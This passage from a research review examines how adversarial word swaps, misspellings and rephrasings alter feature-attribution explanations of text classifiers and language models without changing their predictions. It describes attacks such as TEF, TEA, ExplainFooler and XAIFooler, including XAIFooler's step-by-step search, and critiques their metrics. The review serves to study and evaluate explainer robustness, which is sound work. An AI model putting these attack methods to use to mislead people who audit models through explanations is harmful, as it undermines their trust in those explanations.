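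TEF lowered the correlation further than this baseline on every dataset, model and explainer. In the film review where "power" became "wattage", it cut the correlation to 0.18 while the confidence stayed at 0.99. No model was clearly more robust than the others under saliency or Integrated Gradients. The transformers' attention weights seemed somewhat more robust than the recurrent network's.

Ivankay and colleagues randomised the word order and the synonym choice separately to see how much each contributes to the attack. The attack was only slightly weaker than TEF when it took the words in random order but still chose the best synonym for each. It was only slightly stronger than the fully random baseline when it kept TEF's word order but chose the synonyms at random. Most of the effect therefore comes from trying 15 replacements for each word and keeping the most damaging one. In the previous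 section's example of a 100-word text with 15 swaps, ordering the words takes 100 of the 325 explanations, and an attacker could skip these and weaken the attack only slightly.

The order in which the attacker tries words matters more when the attacker can change only one. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a similar attack that takes replacements from HowNet, a database that describes each word by small units of meaning. For example, "writer" has the units "human", "compile" and "literature", so "poet" and "author" can replace it. They tested 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each dataset. The table gives the rank correlation for BERT. In the first column of results and the last two, the attack starts with the words that matter most to the prediction.

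| Explainer | SST-2, one swap | SST-2, one swap, random order | SST-2, three swaps | IMDB, one swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

Leave-one-out scores each word by how much the predicted probability falls when that word is removed. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the text with noise added to the embeddings. Both gradient methods here multiply the gradient by the embedding, unlike the saliency method that Ivankay and colleagues tested.

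The first swap causes most of the drop in correlation. For the plain gradient on SST-2, one swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.48, and two more lower it only to 0.42. A single swap changes the scores less in longer texts, as the IMDB column illustrates, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Yang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explainers which perturb the input are more stable than those which use gradients. Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients, had a higher correlation after one swap than leave-one-out, which perturbs the input. This was true on both datasets, for BERT and for a recurrent network. The ranking of the five explainers, with LIME first and the plain gradient last, was also the same across the two models and datasets.

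### Later attention layers move more

BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head computes its own attention weights. Averaging all 144 heads would hide differences between them, so Ivankay and colleagues attacked each head separately, changing up to 20% of the words. The attention weights changed more in later layers, but by about the same amount across heads within a layer.

The way a transformer passes information between layers may explain why a synonym swap changes attention weights more in later layers, though this explanation still needs testing. The first layer computes its weights from the words themselves, so a swap directly affects only the weights that involve the new word. By the later layers, information about the new word has spread to other positions, so the swap can affect their weights too. If this explanation is right, attention weights from the last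 layers are the riskiest to read as an explanation of the classifier's prediction.

### Attacking without access to the model

TEF needs many queries to the model and the explainer. To see what an attacker could do without those queries, Ivankay and colleagues built edits for one combination of model and explainer and tested them on another. When about 10% of the words changed, some of these transferred edits lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random swaps did, but they were much less effective than edits built for the target itself. The conference abstract describes the transferred edits only as better than random.

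The published comparison targets a convolutional network and a recurrent network, both explained by Integrated Gradients. In one test, edits built against BERT's attention weights transferred to the convolutional network. Neither target was a transformer, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well edits would transfer to BERT or larger models.

An attack that uses a fixed list of replacements needs even less computation. Ivankay and colleagues ran TEF on half of the test texts, against all their models and explainers. For every word that TEF had replaced, they recorded its most common replacement, and they sorted the words by how often TEF had replaced them. To attack a new text, a program goes down the list and makes every swap that applies until it reaches the perturbation budget, without querying the model.

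On IMDB, the list of swaps begins with "movie" to "cinematographic", "film" to "cine", "good" to "decent", "great" to "whopping" and "bad" to "wicked". On AG News, "reuters" becomes "goldman" and "oil" becomes "tar". The swaps in these lists changed the word scores more than random swaps did in the three cases plotted, all of which applied Integrated Gradients to recurrent networks.

That result tells us more about new texts than about new models. The list drew on edits against all the classifiers in the study, including the ones under attack, so building it requires prior access to them. To show that an unfamiliar model is equally vulnerable, a test would have to build the list without using the target model.

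A later attack, from *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), inserts fixed trigger words instead of swapping existing ones. It targets classifiers that first select part of the text as a rationale and then classify from that part. The triggers changed the rationale but not the prediction. Using BERT as the encoder, or training on rationales marked by people, made the models more susceptible.

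### TEA and the robustness constant

TEF is the older attack that produced "newspaper the delete key". Ivánkay (2023), in *Estimating and Improving the Robustness of Attributions in Text*, a doctoral thesis, explains that the early findings called for a definition that also counts how much the sentence changes. The TEA paper turns the ratio mentioned in the first section into a robustness constant, *k*:

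$$k(s)=\max_{s'\in N(s)}\frac{d\,[A(s',F,l),\,A(s,F,l)]}{d_s(s',s)}$$

Here *d<sub>s</sub>* is the distance between the two texts, and the other symbols are as before. A high *k* means low robustness. The measure is based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change relative to its input. The constant for a model and explainer is the average of *k*(*s*) over a dataset.

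With *r* for the Pearson correlation of the attributions and *c* for the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings, the printed formulas are *d* = (1 − *r*)/2 and *d<sub>s</sub>* = (1 − *c*)/2. For the change from "press" to "hit", *r* is -0.05 and *c* is 0.98:

$$k=\frac{(1+0.05)/2}{(1-0.98)/2}=\frac{0.525}{0.01}=52.5$$

The paper gives 30. Rounding can't explain the gap, because with the halving in the denominator, any similarity that rounds to 0.98 would give a *k* between 42 and 70. Without the halving, the text distance is 0.02 and *k* is about 26, or between 21 and 35 allowing for rounding. All six values of *k* that Ivankay and colleagues print beside their example texts fit the distance without the halving. The slip doesn't affect comparisons between TEA and TEF if both used the same distance, but anyone comparing a new result with these values needs to know which version to use.

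A high *k* can also come from an edit that barely changes the explanation. If a swap leaves the correlation at 0.9 and the text similarity at 0.999, *k* is 0.05/0.001 = 50 without the halving, well above the 30 for "hit the delete key". Most users would not notice such a change in the scores. *k* should therefore be read alongside the correlation, and Ivankay and colleagues report both.

TEA gets its replacements from a masked language model, a network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. The attack ranks the words as TEF does, hides the top ones, and takes 15 suggestions for each from DistilBERT. To save time, it hides several words at once. For a 100-word text with a limit of 15 words, hiding five at a time takes three calls to the language model instead of 15. In the experiments, it hid up to 15% of the text at once, the same share that was hidden during DistilBERT's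 training. The final version took about as long as TEF, while a version that used full-size BERT and hid one word at a time took roughly twice as long.

As published, TEA keeps the replacement with the largest change in attributions, the numerator of *k*, and does not use text distance to choose it. Any gain in closeness to the original text must therefore come from the language model's suggestions.

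For example, one news report says Intel is expected "to introduce a chip that adds support" for a version of wi-fi. TEF changes this to "to insert a dies that summing support", and TEA changes it to "to launch a specification that added support". The correlation is almost the same, at 0.28 for TEF and 0.27 for TEA, but the text similarity is 0.91 for TEF and 0.98 for TEA. The higher similarity alone raises *k* from 4 for TEF to 20 for TEA.

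Ivankay and colleagues plotted *k* against the share of words changed for the same five datasets and 16 combinations of model and explainer, then compared the areas under the curves. With a sentence encoder as the text distance, TEA's area was 30 to 50% larger than TEF's for most combinations. With the relative rise in perplexity as the distance, it was 50 to 150% larger. TEA's edits changed the attributions more than TEF's did and were at least as close to the original texts.

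The perplexity result follows partly from TEA's design, which picks words that one language model assigns high probability, and GPT-2's perplexity tends to be lower for such words. The perplexity distance, as printed, also becomes negative if an edit makes a text more predictable than the original, and *k* then has no sensible meaning. The gain measured with sentence encoders is better evidence, if the encoders distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

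### Are the replacements really synonyms?

Many of the substituted words aren't English synonyms of the originals. ExplainFooler turned "a charming and often affecting journey" into "a beautifull and often afflicted rook", and the label stayed positive. In another review, "slow" became "lent", French for "slow". The synonym embeddings evidently contain many French words, since "mignon" (cute) replaced "charming" and TEF's fixed lists change "new" to "nouvelle" and "story" to "conte". Such edits help show how a classifier handles garbled input, but readers would notice them at once.

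In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined where attacks on predictions get their replacement words. ExplainFooler and TEF use the same synonym embeddings as these attacks, and TEA uses the same masking method with a smaller model. Chiang and Lee took words that an earlier attack had replaced in AG News reports, collected 30 candidates for each, and checked them against WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", for instance, "commend" fits the sense of "recommend" but "urge" doesn't.

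| Average number among 30 candidates | Synonym embeddings | BERT, word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 |

These counts probably make the candidates look worse than they are. WordNet's lists are short, a word outside them can still fit the sentence, and nobody rated the candidates in the last row. TEF and TEA also use only the first 15 candidates, which should be closer on average than the next 15. But a masked language model predicts a replacement from the surrounding text, without the original word, so its suggestions can fit the sentence and still change the meaning, which is how "streak" could become "steelers" in the sports report.

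The checks meant to catch bad replacements are also weak. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news report with random common words, and the sentence encoder's similarity score stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. ExplainFooler's similarity limit of 0.5 would therefore exclude almost nothing. This also makes *k* less reliable, because a swap that reverses the meaning can give it the same small denominator as one that preserves the meaning. Requiring the predicted label to stay the same gives some protection in film reviews, where changing "good" to "bad" would often flip the prediction, but less in news reports, where changing the politician or the company usually leaves the topic the same.

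Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per report into the wrong form, and LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors on average. ExplainFooler and TEA both count new grammatical errors with LanguageTool, so their counts are probably too low. ExplainFooler's count on SST-2 was already 0.5 to 0.8 errors per sentence. The edited sentences for DistilBERT had an average perplexity of about 286, compared with 131 for the originals.

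Yang and colleagues had four postgraduates rate how similar in meaning the original and edited texts were, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The average ratings were between 2.72 and 2.82 after one swap and between 2.12 and 2.41 after three. The first swap also causes most of the change in the word scores, so the one-swap results are the best evidence that edits which mostly keep the meaning can reorder an explanation. For BERT on SST-2, the rank correlation between the word scores before and after one swap was 0.71 for Integrated Gradients and 0.48 for the plain gradient, with the attack free to choose the replacement that changed the scores most.

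Synonym swaps seldom change the highest-scoring word when they aren't chosen for their effect on the scores. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 to 20% of words with WordNet synonyms and explained the predictions with leave-one-out scores. The highest-scoring word changed in about 3% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and in about 2% for four Qwen and Llama language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This test is milder than the ExplainFooler, TEF and TEA attacks because it swaps words regardless of their effect on the scores and doesn't count reordering below the top word. It therefore provides little evidence of how the larger models would fare against such attacks. The experiments with those three attacks include no model larger than RoBERTa.

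## How much of the measured change in LIME explanations is caused by the edit?

The edit causes about half of the measured change, or probably somewhat less. LIME deletes words at random, so its scores vary between runs even on an unedited text. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) compared this variation with the effect of XAIFooler, an attack they designed for LIME. On average across three datasets and three classifiers, LIME's explanations of unedited texts changed 44 to 54% as much as they did under the attack, depending on the measure.

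### Why the scores vary on an unchanged text

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME samples. For a text with *d* distinct words, LIME draws a random number from 1 to *d*, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. By default it does this 5,000 times before fitting its linear model.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of that number, so 500 samples should give about 3.2 times the error of 5,000. The proof doesn't help in choosing a sample size, because the size it guarantees to be sufficient grows with the ninth power of *d* and, at LIME's default settings, includes a factor of more than 10⁶⁹.

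Burger and colleagues therefore measured the noise by explaining unedited texts with 5,000 samples and again with other sample counts between 1,000 and 7,000. On average, the explanations were 84% similar for patients' descriptions of their symptoms (about 29 words each), 82% for tweets (11 words) and 71.5% for IMDB film reviews (230 words). Most of the other counts were below 5,000, so two runs at 5,000 would probably agree somewhat better.

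ExplainFooler's tests used only 500 samples, half the smallest number that Burger and colleagues tried. The noise from using so few samples lowers the correlation between old and new scores whatever the edit does, so LIME looks more fragile than it is. The attack's search makes this worse by keeping the version whose scores changed most, which favours versions where the noise happened to be large.

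Sinha and colleagues' results for AG News are consistent with sampling noise causing part of the measured change. When under 10% of words were replaced at random, the rank correlation between LIME's explanations before and after the edit was 0.71 for DistilBERT and 0.61 for RoBERTa. These values are 0.15 and 0.21 lower than for Integrated Gradients, which has no sampling noise. Searching for the most damaging version by L2 norm lowered LIME's correlations only slightly further, to 0.65 and 0.58. The two explainers may also respond differently to edits, so we can't tell how much of the gap is noise without a test on unedited texts.

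### How XAIFooler works

Burger and colleagues had a second objection to ExplainFooler, which is that it may replace the highest-scored words, and this naturally changes the explanation. XAIFooler leaves those words alone and works as follows:

1. Run LIME on the original text. Set aside function words and the *k* highest-ranked words, where *k* is 5 for film reviews, 3 for symptom descriptions and 2 for tweets.
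2. As ExplainFooler does, rank the remaining words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction.
3. Go down this list. For each word, collect replacements with the same part of speech from the synonym embeddings, and run LIME on each edited text.
4. Keep the replacement that makes the new explanation least similar to the original one. The predicted class must stay the same, the top *k* words must still appear in the explanation, and at least one of them must end up with a lower rank.
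5. Stop at the perturbation budget, which is 10% of the words, or three words in short texts. (The paper's appendix gives 20%.)

In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The prediction stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from the top three to 11th place. This drop is larger than typical noise, since the top words in symptom descriptions moved by an average of 1.3 to 3.1 places without any edit.

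Another example relies more on how LIME handles repeated words. The attack changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that a hate-speech classifier had flagged, and the tweet already contained "thinking". LIME gives all copies of a word one score, so the edit merged two features into one. "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first, and "liberals" dropped from first to second.

### Rank-biased overlap

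To compare two explanations, XAIFooler uses rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced for ranked lists such as search results. It gives the top of the list more weight and works even if the lists contain different words. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define it, apart from a small rearrangement,

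$$RBO=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here *d* is a depth in the list, not a number of words, and the agreement *A<sub>d</sub>* is the share of the top *d* words that the two lists have in common. RBO runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the top ranks. XAIFooler uses 0.75 for film reviews, 0.49 for symptom descriptions and 0.32 for tweets, so the comparison of the two first-ranked words gets 25%, 51% and 68% of the weight.

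The invented example from the first section, where "plot" became "story", works out like this with *p* = 0.5:

| Depth | Word before | Word after | Shared so far | Agreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | story | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | painfully | slow | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | plot | painfully | 2 | 0.67 | 0.125 |
| 4 | is | the | 2 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 5 | the | is | 4 | 0.8 | 0.031 |

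The weighted sum of the agreements is 0.26. Identical lists would score 0.97 over these five depths, because the remaining 3% of the weight belongs to deeper ranks. The rank correlation for the same edit was 0.6. RBO is much lower because a new word took first place, so the agreement at depth 1, which carries half the weight, is zero.

### XAIFooler against no edit at all

Burger and colleagues measured how many places the top *k* words moved, how much their order changed (1 minus the rank correlation, with negative correlations set to 0) and what share of them stayed in the top *k*. The table averages their results over BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on the three datasets. Two of the attacks they compared with XAIFooler are versions of it that replace RBO with ExplainFooler's measures, the L2 norm and the location of mass.

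| | Places moved | 1 − rank correlation | Top words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 0.29 | 85% |
| Random edits | 3.5 | 0.40 | 79% |
| Location of mass | 2.4 | 0.27 | 88% |
| L2 norm | 5.0 | 0.51 | 75% |
| XAIFooler | 6.1 | 0.59 | 73% |

Burger and colleagues report that XAIFooler raised the first two measures by 128% and 101% and lowered the third by 14.63%, compared with no edit. The differences from the L2 version, the next best attack, were 22%, 16% and 3.15%. On tweets, however, the L2 version pushed at least as many words out of the top *k* as XAIFooler did, for all three classifiers.

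The top words moved 2.7 places without any edit and 6.1 places under attack, an increase of 128%, so noise accounted for 44% of the movement under attack. That share was higher in longer texts, at 27% for tweets, 41% for symptom descriptions and 48% for film reviews.

Even these figures probably overstate the edits' effect. XAIFooler runs LIME on many edited texts and keeps those whose explanations change most, so, like ExplainFooler, it partly selects for noise. A fair baseline would be the most different result from the same number of LIME runs on the unedited text. If the baseline in the table is an average over ordinary reruns, the edits account for less than the remaining 46 to 56%.

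The location-of-mass row is also a reason for some caution about the baseline. That attack edited the texts, yet it moved the top words less than making no edit did, which is hard to explain if both used the same LIME settings. Burger and colleagues note that the attack often reached its target after few edits, but this would explain a result close to the baseline, not one below it.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a study of tabular data, gives little reason to expect that checking how well LIME's linear model fits the classifier will reveal unreliable scores. The quality of the fit stayed almost constant across conditions in which LIME's scores changed. The study measured LIME's noise separately by rerunning it with different random seeds, which is the more useful check.

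### Does the choice of measure exaggerate the change?

Researchers often call an attack a success once the similarity falls below a chosen threshold. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT with nine similarity measures, using each one both to guide the attack and to judge it. With a threshold of 50% on symptom descriptions, the success rate was 98% for the Jaccard index (the number of words the lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both), 24% for RBO with *p* = 0.5, and 2% for a version of the Jaccard index weighted by LIME's scores.

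The measure they call Kendall's tau gave 100%, and they rightly reject it as too sensitive. The printed formula counts the positions where the two lists have different words, whereas the usual Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that have changed order. If the first of six words drops to last place and the other five each move up by one, every position differs and the similarity is zero, although 10 of the 15 pairs are still in the same order.

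Most of these measures also treat a word and its synonym as unrelated. In an example from *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025), "heartburn" ranked first in the explanation of a symptom description. After the attack changed "I have a lot of heartburn" to "I got a batch of indigestion", "indigestion" ranked fifth. A standard comparison counts "heartburn" as lost and "indigestion" as new.

Burger's remedy is to give partial credit for each replaced word. For the Jaccard index of explanations *A* and *B*,

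$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A} Syn(a,M(a))}{|A\cup B|}$$

*M*(*a*) is the word in *a*'s place after the attack, and *Syn* is a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 1 for an unchanged word. Burger took the similarity scores from GloVe word vectors trained on tweets. In the "plot" and "story" example, the two top-three lists share two of four distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 0.5. If "plot" and "story" had a similarity of 0.8, the weighted index would be 2.8/4 = 0.7.

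Burger applied this correction to the same kind of attack on DistilBERT. The table gives the average success rate over thresholds of 30, 40, 50 and 60%. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moved.

| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, synonyms credited | Symptoms | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
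| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

Treating synonyms as the same word hardly changes RBO with *p* = 0.5, because a synonym counts fully only if it keeps the original word's place near the top. In the "heartburn" example, it raises the Jaccard index from 0.50 to 0.62 but RBO only from 0.16 to 0.17, since "indigestion" came fifth. In the "plot" example, matching "story" to "plot" would raise RBO only from 0.26 to 0.33. The synonym objection mostly doesn't apply to XAIFooler's main results, because they track the top words, which the attack doesn't replace.

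Crediting synonyms changed the success rates in the Jaccard rows more than it changed the similarities. The attack stops as soon as the similarity drops below the threshold, so most successes lie just under it and a modest correction lifts them back over. For tweets with a threshold of 50%, crediting synonyms raised the average similarity of the successful attacks from 0.46 to 0.61, and the success rate fell from 88% to zero. Averaged over the thresholds, the similarity rose from 0.42 to 0.59 for tweets and from 0.43 to 0.54 for symptom descriptions. Synonyms therefore accounted for about 20 to 30% of the dissimilarity that the Jaccard index had measured.

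Burger also rescored finished attacks instead of running new ones, which would have taken more than a month on one graphics processor. Burger argues that rescoring understates the benefit of synonym credit. It seems more likely to overstate the benefit, because an attack guided by the corrected measure would search for edits that still score badly under it, and would succeed more often than the table shows.

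The results also depend on the source of the synonym scores. Word vectors like GloVe assign some similarity even to unrelated words. When Burger counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, the Jaccard success rates were 34% for tweets and 28% for symptom descriptions, instead of 1% and 8%. WordNet misses many acceptable replacements, so the right figures probably lie in between. The footrule results are harder to trust, because the average similarity for tweets was higher with WordNet (0.79) than with GloVe (0.61), when WordNet's stricter rule should have lowered it. Something other than synonyms must be affecting that measure.

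### A better search finds more fragile texts

In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) tested whether XAIFooler's greedy search misses damaging edits. They replaced it with a small genetic search, with 10 edited texts and up to 10 generations. The genetic search took about 3.5 times as long per text.

On symptom descriptions, the share of attacks that pushed RBO (*p* = 0.5) below 30% rose from 9% with the greedy search to 45% with the genetic search. On tweets, it rose from 15% to 24%. Each setting had about 20 texts, so the first increase was from roughly two successes to nine, and the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain also depended on the measure. With Spearman's footrule and the same threshold, the genetic search did slightly worse than the greedy one on both datasets.

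The genetic search sometimes found edits that read more naturally, as well as edits that changed the explanation more. In one symptom description, changing "really sick" to "truly sick" was enough to lower RBO to 0.49, while the greedy search needed the ungrammatical "a batches" for "a lot" to get the same result. But a longer search also runs LIME more often, which gives it more chances to select an edit because of an unusual run. Explaining both versions of that text several times with fresh samples would show whether the change to "truly" causes the drop in similarity.

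## Do misspellings and rephrasings also move the scores, and does this hold for large language models?

Misspellings can change a small classifier's word scores more often than synonym swaps. In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) compared four kinds of edit on RoBERTa, and misspelling had the highest success rate, at 86%. Rephrasing a prompt also changes the scores in large language models, though how much depends heavily on the explainer. But the tests on those models measure ordinary variation, and nobody seems to have searched for the most damaging edit.

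### How a typo splits a word

A typo can turn one token into several. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) give the example of "young", a single token that becomes "you" and "neg" when misspelled as "youneg". *Adv-BERT* (2020) had already suggested this splitting as a reason for BERT's sensitivity to typos.

When a tokenizer splits a misspelled word into pieces, the rule for merging the pieces' scores can decide whether an attack succeeds. In a made-up example, "the film is charming" becomes "the film is charmng", and the tokenizer splits the last word into "char", "m" and "ng", with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and -0.4. The last column gives the cosine similarity to the original scores, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

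| | the | film | is | charming | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| After, pieces added up | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| After, pieces averaged | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| After, largest absolute value | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

All three lower rows describe the same explanation. If an attack counts as successful when the cosine drops below 0.6, this one succeeds only if the researcher averages the pieces. The most important word also depends on the rule. It is still "charming" if the researcher keeps the piece with the largest absolute value, but "film" under the other two rules. Only adding up the pieces preserves the total of 0.9.

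Atmakuri and colleagues average the pieces, which exaggerates the change, but there is a limit to how much averaging can do by itself. Suppose that the typos leave every word's total score unchanged and split no word into more than *k* pieces. Averaging then divides a word's score by at most *k*, and the cosine cannot fall below

$$\frac{2\sqrt{k}}{k+1}$$

The cosine is 0.87 for three pieces and falls to 0.6 only at nine pieces. A much lower cosine therefore means the scores themselves have changed.

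### Four kinds of edit on RoBERTa

Atmakuri and colleagues explained RoBERTa's predictions with Integrated Gradients on 872 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 validation set). Their misspelling attack takes the word with the highest positive score and replaces it with a misspelling from a list that covers more than 6,000 common words. If the word isn't on the list, the attack replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, as in "astoumding" for "astounding". A greedy search repeats this on more words until the cosine similarity falls below a threshold or about 30% of the words have changed.

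The other attacks replace words with synonyms, change their grammatical form (inflection), or delete the words with the lowest scores. An attack succeeds if the predicted label stays the same and the cosine similarity between the old and new scores is low enough.

| Edit | Words edited, on average | Label changed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 4.3% | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 9.0% | 67.1% |
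| Inflection | 2.0 | 1.2% | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 5.5% | 32.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that small changes can disturb the explanation for up to 86% of samples, which is the result for misspelling alone. It is not entirely clear which threshold this figure uses. The paper mentions 0.5 for the deletion search and 0.6 in its discussion of misspellings, where about 770 of the 872 sentences fell below 0.6. The choice matters less because 705 sentences (81%) had a cosine below 0.5 while the edited text kept a similarity in meaning above 0.7. Most misspelled sentences had a cosine of around 0.4, well below what averaging three or four pieces could produce by itself.

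A cosine of 0.6 is also a stricter test than it sounds. Unlike the Pearson correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average score first, so it tends to be higher when most scores are positive. In the invented example from the first section, where "plot" became "story", the cosine is 0.54 and the Pearson correlation is only 0.12.

The ranking of the four edits is less reliable than the high success rate for misspelling, because the attacks change different words. Misspelling starts with the most important word and deletion with the least important ones, so deletion was bound to look weaker. Removing a single low-scored word succeeded for only 7% of sentences. A fair comparison would have to apply each edit to the same words.

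The study also has no random baseline, so it can't show how many of the 86% would have changed if the typo had been in a random word. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that misspelling the top word spreads its score over the rest of the sentence. The new scores could accurately reflect the model's behaviour. If RoBERTa no longer recognises "astoumding", it must rely on other words to reach the same label, and a good explainer should show that. The rule that protects explanatory edges in graph attacks would exclude this kind of successful attack.

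### What is the output of a generative model?

A classifier produces one output per text, but a generative model writes a token, adds it to its input and predicts the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that "explaining the output" can therefore mean several things. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An explanation of why "noir" came next can reasonably give high scores to "Le chien est", since those words are part of the input by then. An explanation of where the meaning of "noir" came from should give a high score to "black". A third explanation scores the prompt's influence on the whole French sentence.

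Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to 120 questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. When every earlier token could receive a score, the tokens the model had generated got 29% of the total and the question got 25%. Someone who wanted to know which part of the question mattered could easily misread such an explanation.

This ambiguity also affects tests of fragility. An edit to the prompt might preserve the next token, the whole answer or only the answer's meaning, which are increasingly loose definitions of an unchanged prediction. If the edited prompt leads to a differently worded answer, the explainer also has to score different generated tokens.

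### Rephrasing the prompt

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, tested whether scores survive a change from the active to the passive voice. Their explainer, HETA, scores the influence of token *i* on the next token as

$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

*M<sub>i</sub>* measures how much information flows from the token to the prediction through the attention layers. *S<sub>i</sub>* is the curvature of the model's output around the token's embedding, which captures effects that the gradient alone does not. *I<sub>i</sub>* is the change in the predicted probabilities when the explainer masks the token. The weights β and γ were both 0.5.

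The test matches words between the two versions of a sentence and computes the rank correlation of the matched words' scores. A separate test adds random noise to the embeddings and records the average standard deviation of each token's score. The table gives the results for HETA and for versions of it with parts removed. By default, the paper's stress tests use Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, and questions about short stories.

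| Explainer | Correlation, active and passive | Variation under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.91 | 0.025 |
| Attention flow only | 0.72 | 0.031 |
| Masking only | 0.70 | 0.022 |
| Curvature only | 0.54 | 0.087 |
| Curvature and masking, no attention flow | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| Full HETA, all tokens given equal flow | 0.61 | 0.038 |

Pramanik and colleagues also plot HETA ahead of rival explainers in both tests, but they give no numbers for the rivals. The range from 0.54 to 0.91 for the same model suggests that much of the instability comes from the explainer. But their definition of the test doesn't require the next token to stay the same, so some of the change may reflect a different prediction. The noise test is weak evidence about discrete edits, because the noisy embeddings don't correspond to real words. Its result also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score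 would double the variation without changing the ranking.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts for GPT-2 and compared explanations only when the model's output had not changed. They scored whole blocks of the prompt, such as the question or a retrieved passage. The rank correlation between explanations was 0.81 for an explainer that removes one block at a time, 0.68 for attention weights, and 0.31 for their own explainer, RISE.

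The most stable of these methods isn't necessarily the best, because a ranking dominated by one block is easy to reproduce however the model uses the passages. In one example, the removal method gave the question 0.92 of the total score and most of the passages nothing, because GPT-2 can hardly answer without a question.

Sengupta and colleagues defend RISE's low figure by arguing that it deliberately moves credit away from repeated material. RISE scores a block by the information it adds beyond the rest of the prompt, so two identical copies of a passage both score zero because each makes the other redundant. But this means that copying the decisive passage would erase its score even though the model still depends on it.

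Rephrasing also affects tools for finding the cause of a harmful answer. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) evaluates a method for finding the turns in a conversation that led a model to fail. When the researchers paraphrased every user turn but left the model's replies unchanged, the method's F1 score for finding these turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged turns that are correct with the share of correct turns that the method flags. The score for finding the exact passages fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0.

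### What typos do inside large models

Researchers have studied how large models process typos more than how typos change the models' explanations. Tsuji and colleagues had Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models name a word from its definition, with typos in the definition's most important words. With one typo, the smallest Gemma 2 model kept 86% of its correct answers and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, kept 95%. Someone attacking a larger model's explanations would therefore have more typos to choose from that don't change the answer.

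The control splits a word without misspelling it, for instance "young" into "y" and "oung". The attention heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention over more of the context when the text had typos than when it was clean or only had split words. Typos could therefore change an explanation based on those heads' attention weights, even with a perfect rule for merging the pieces.

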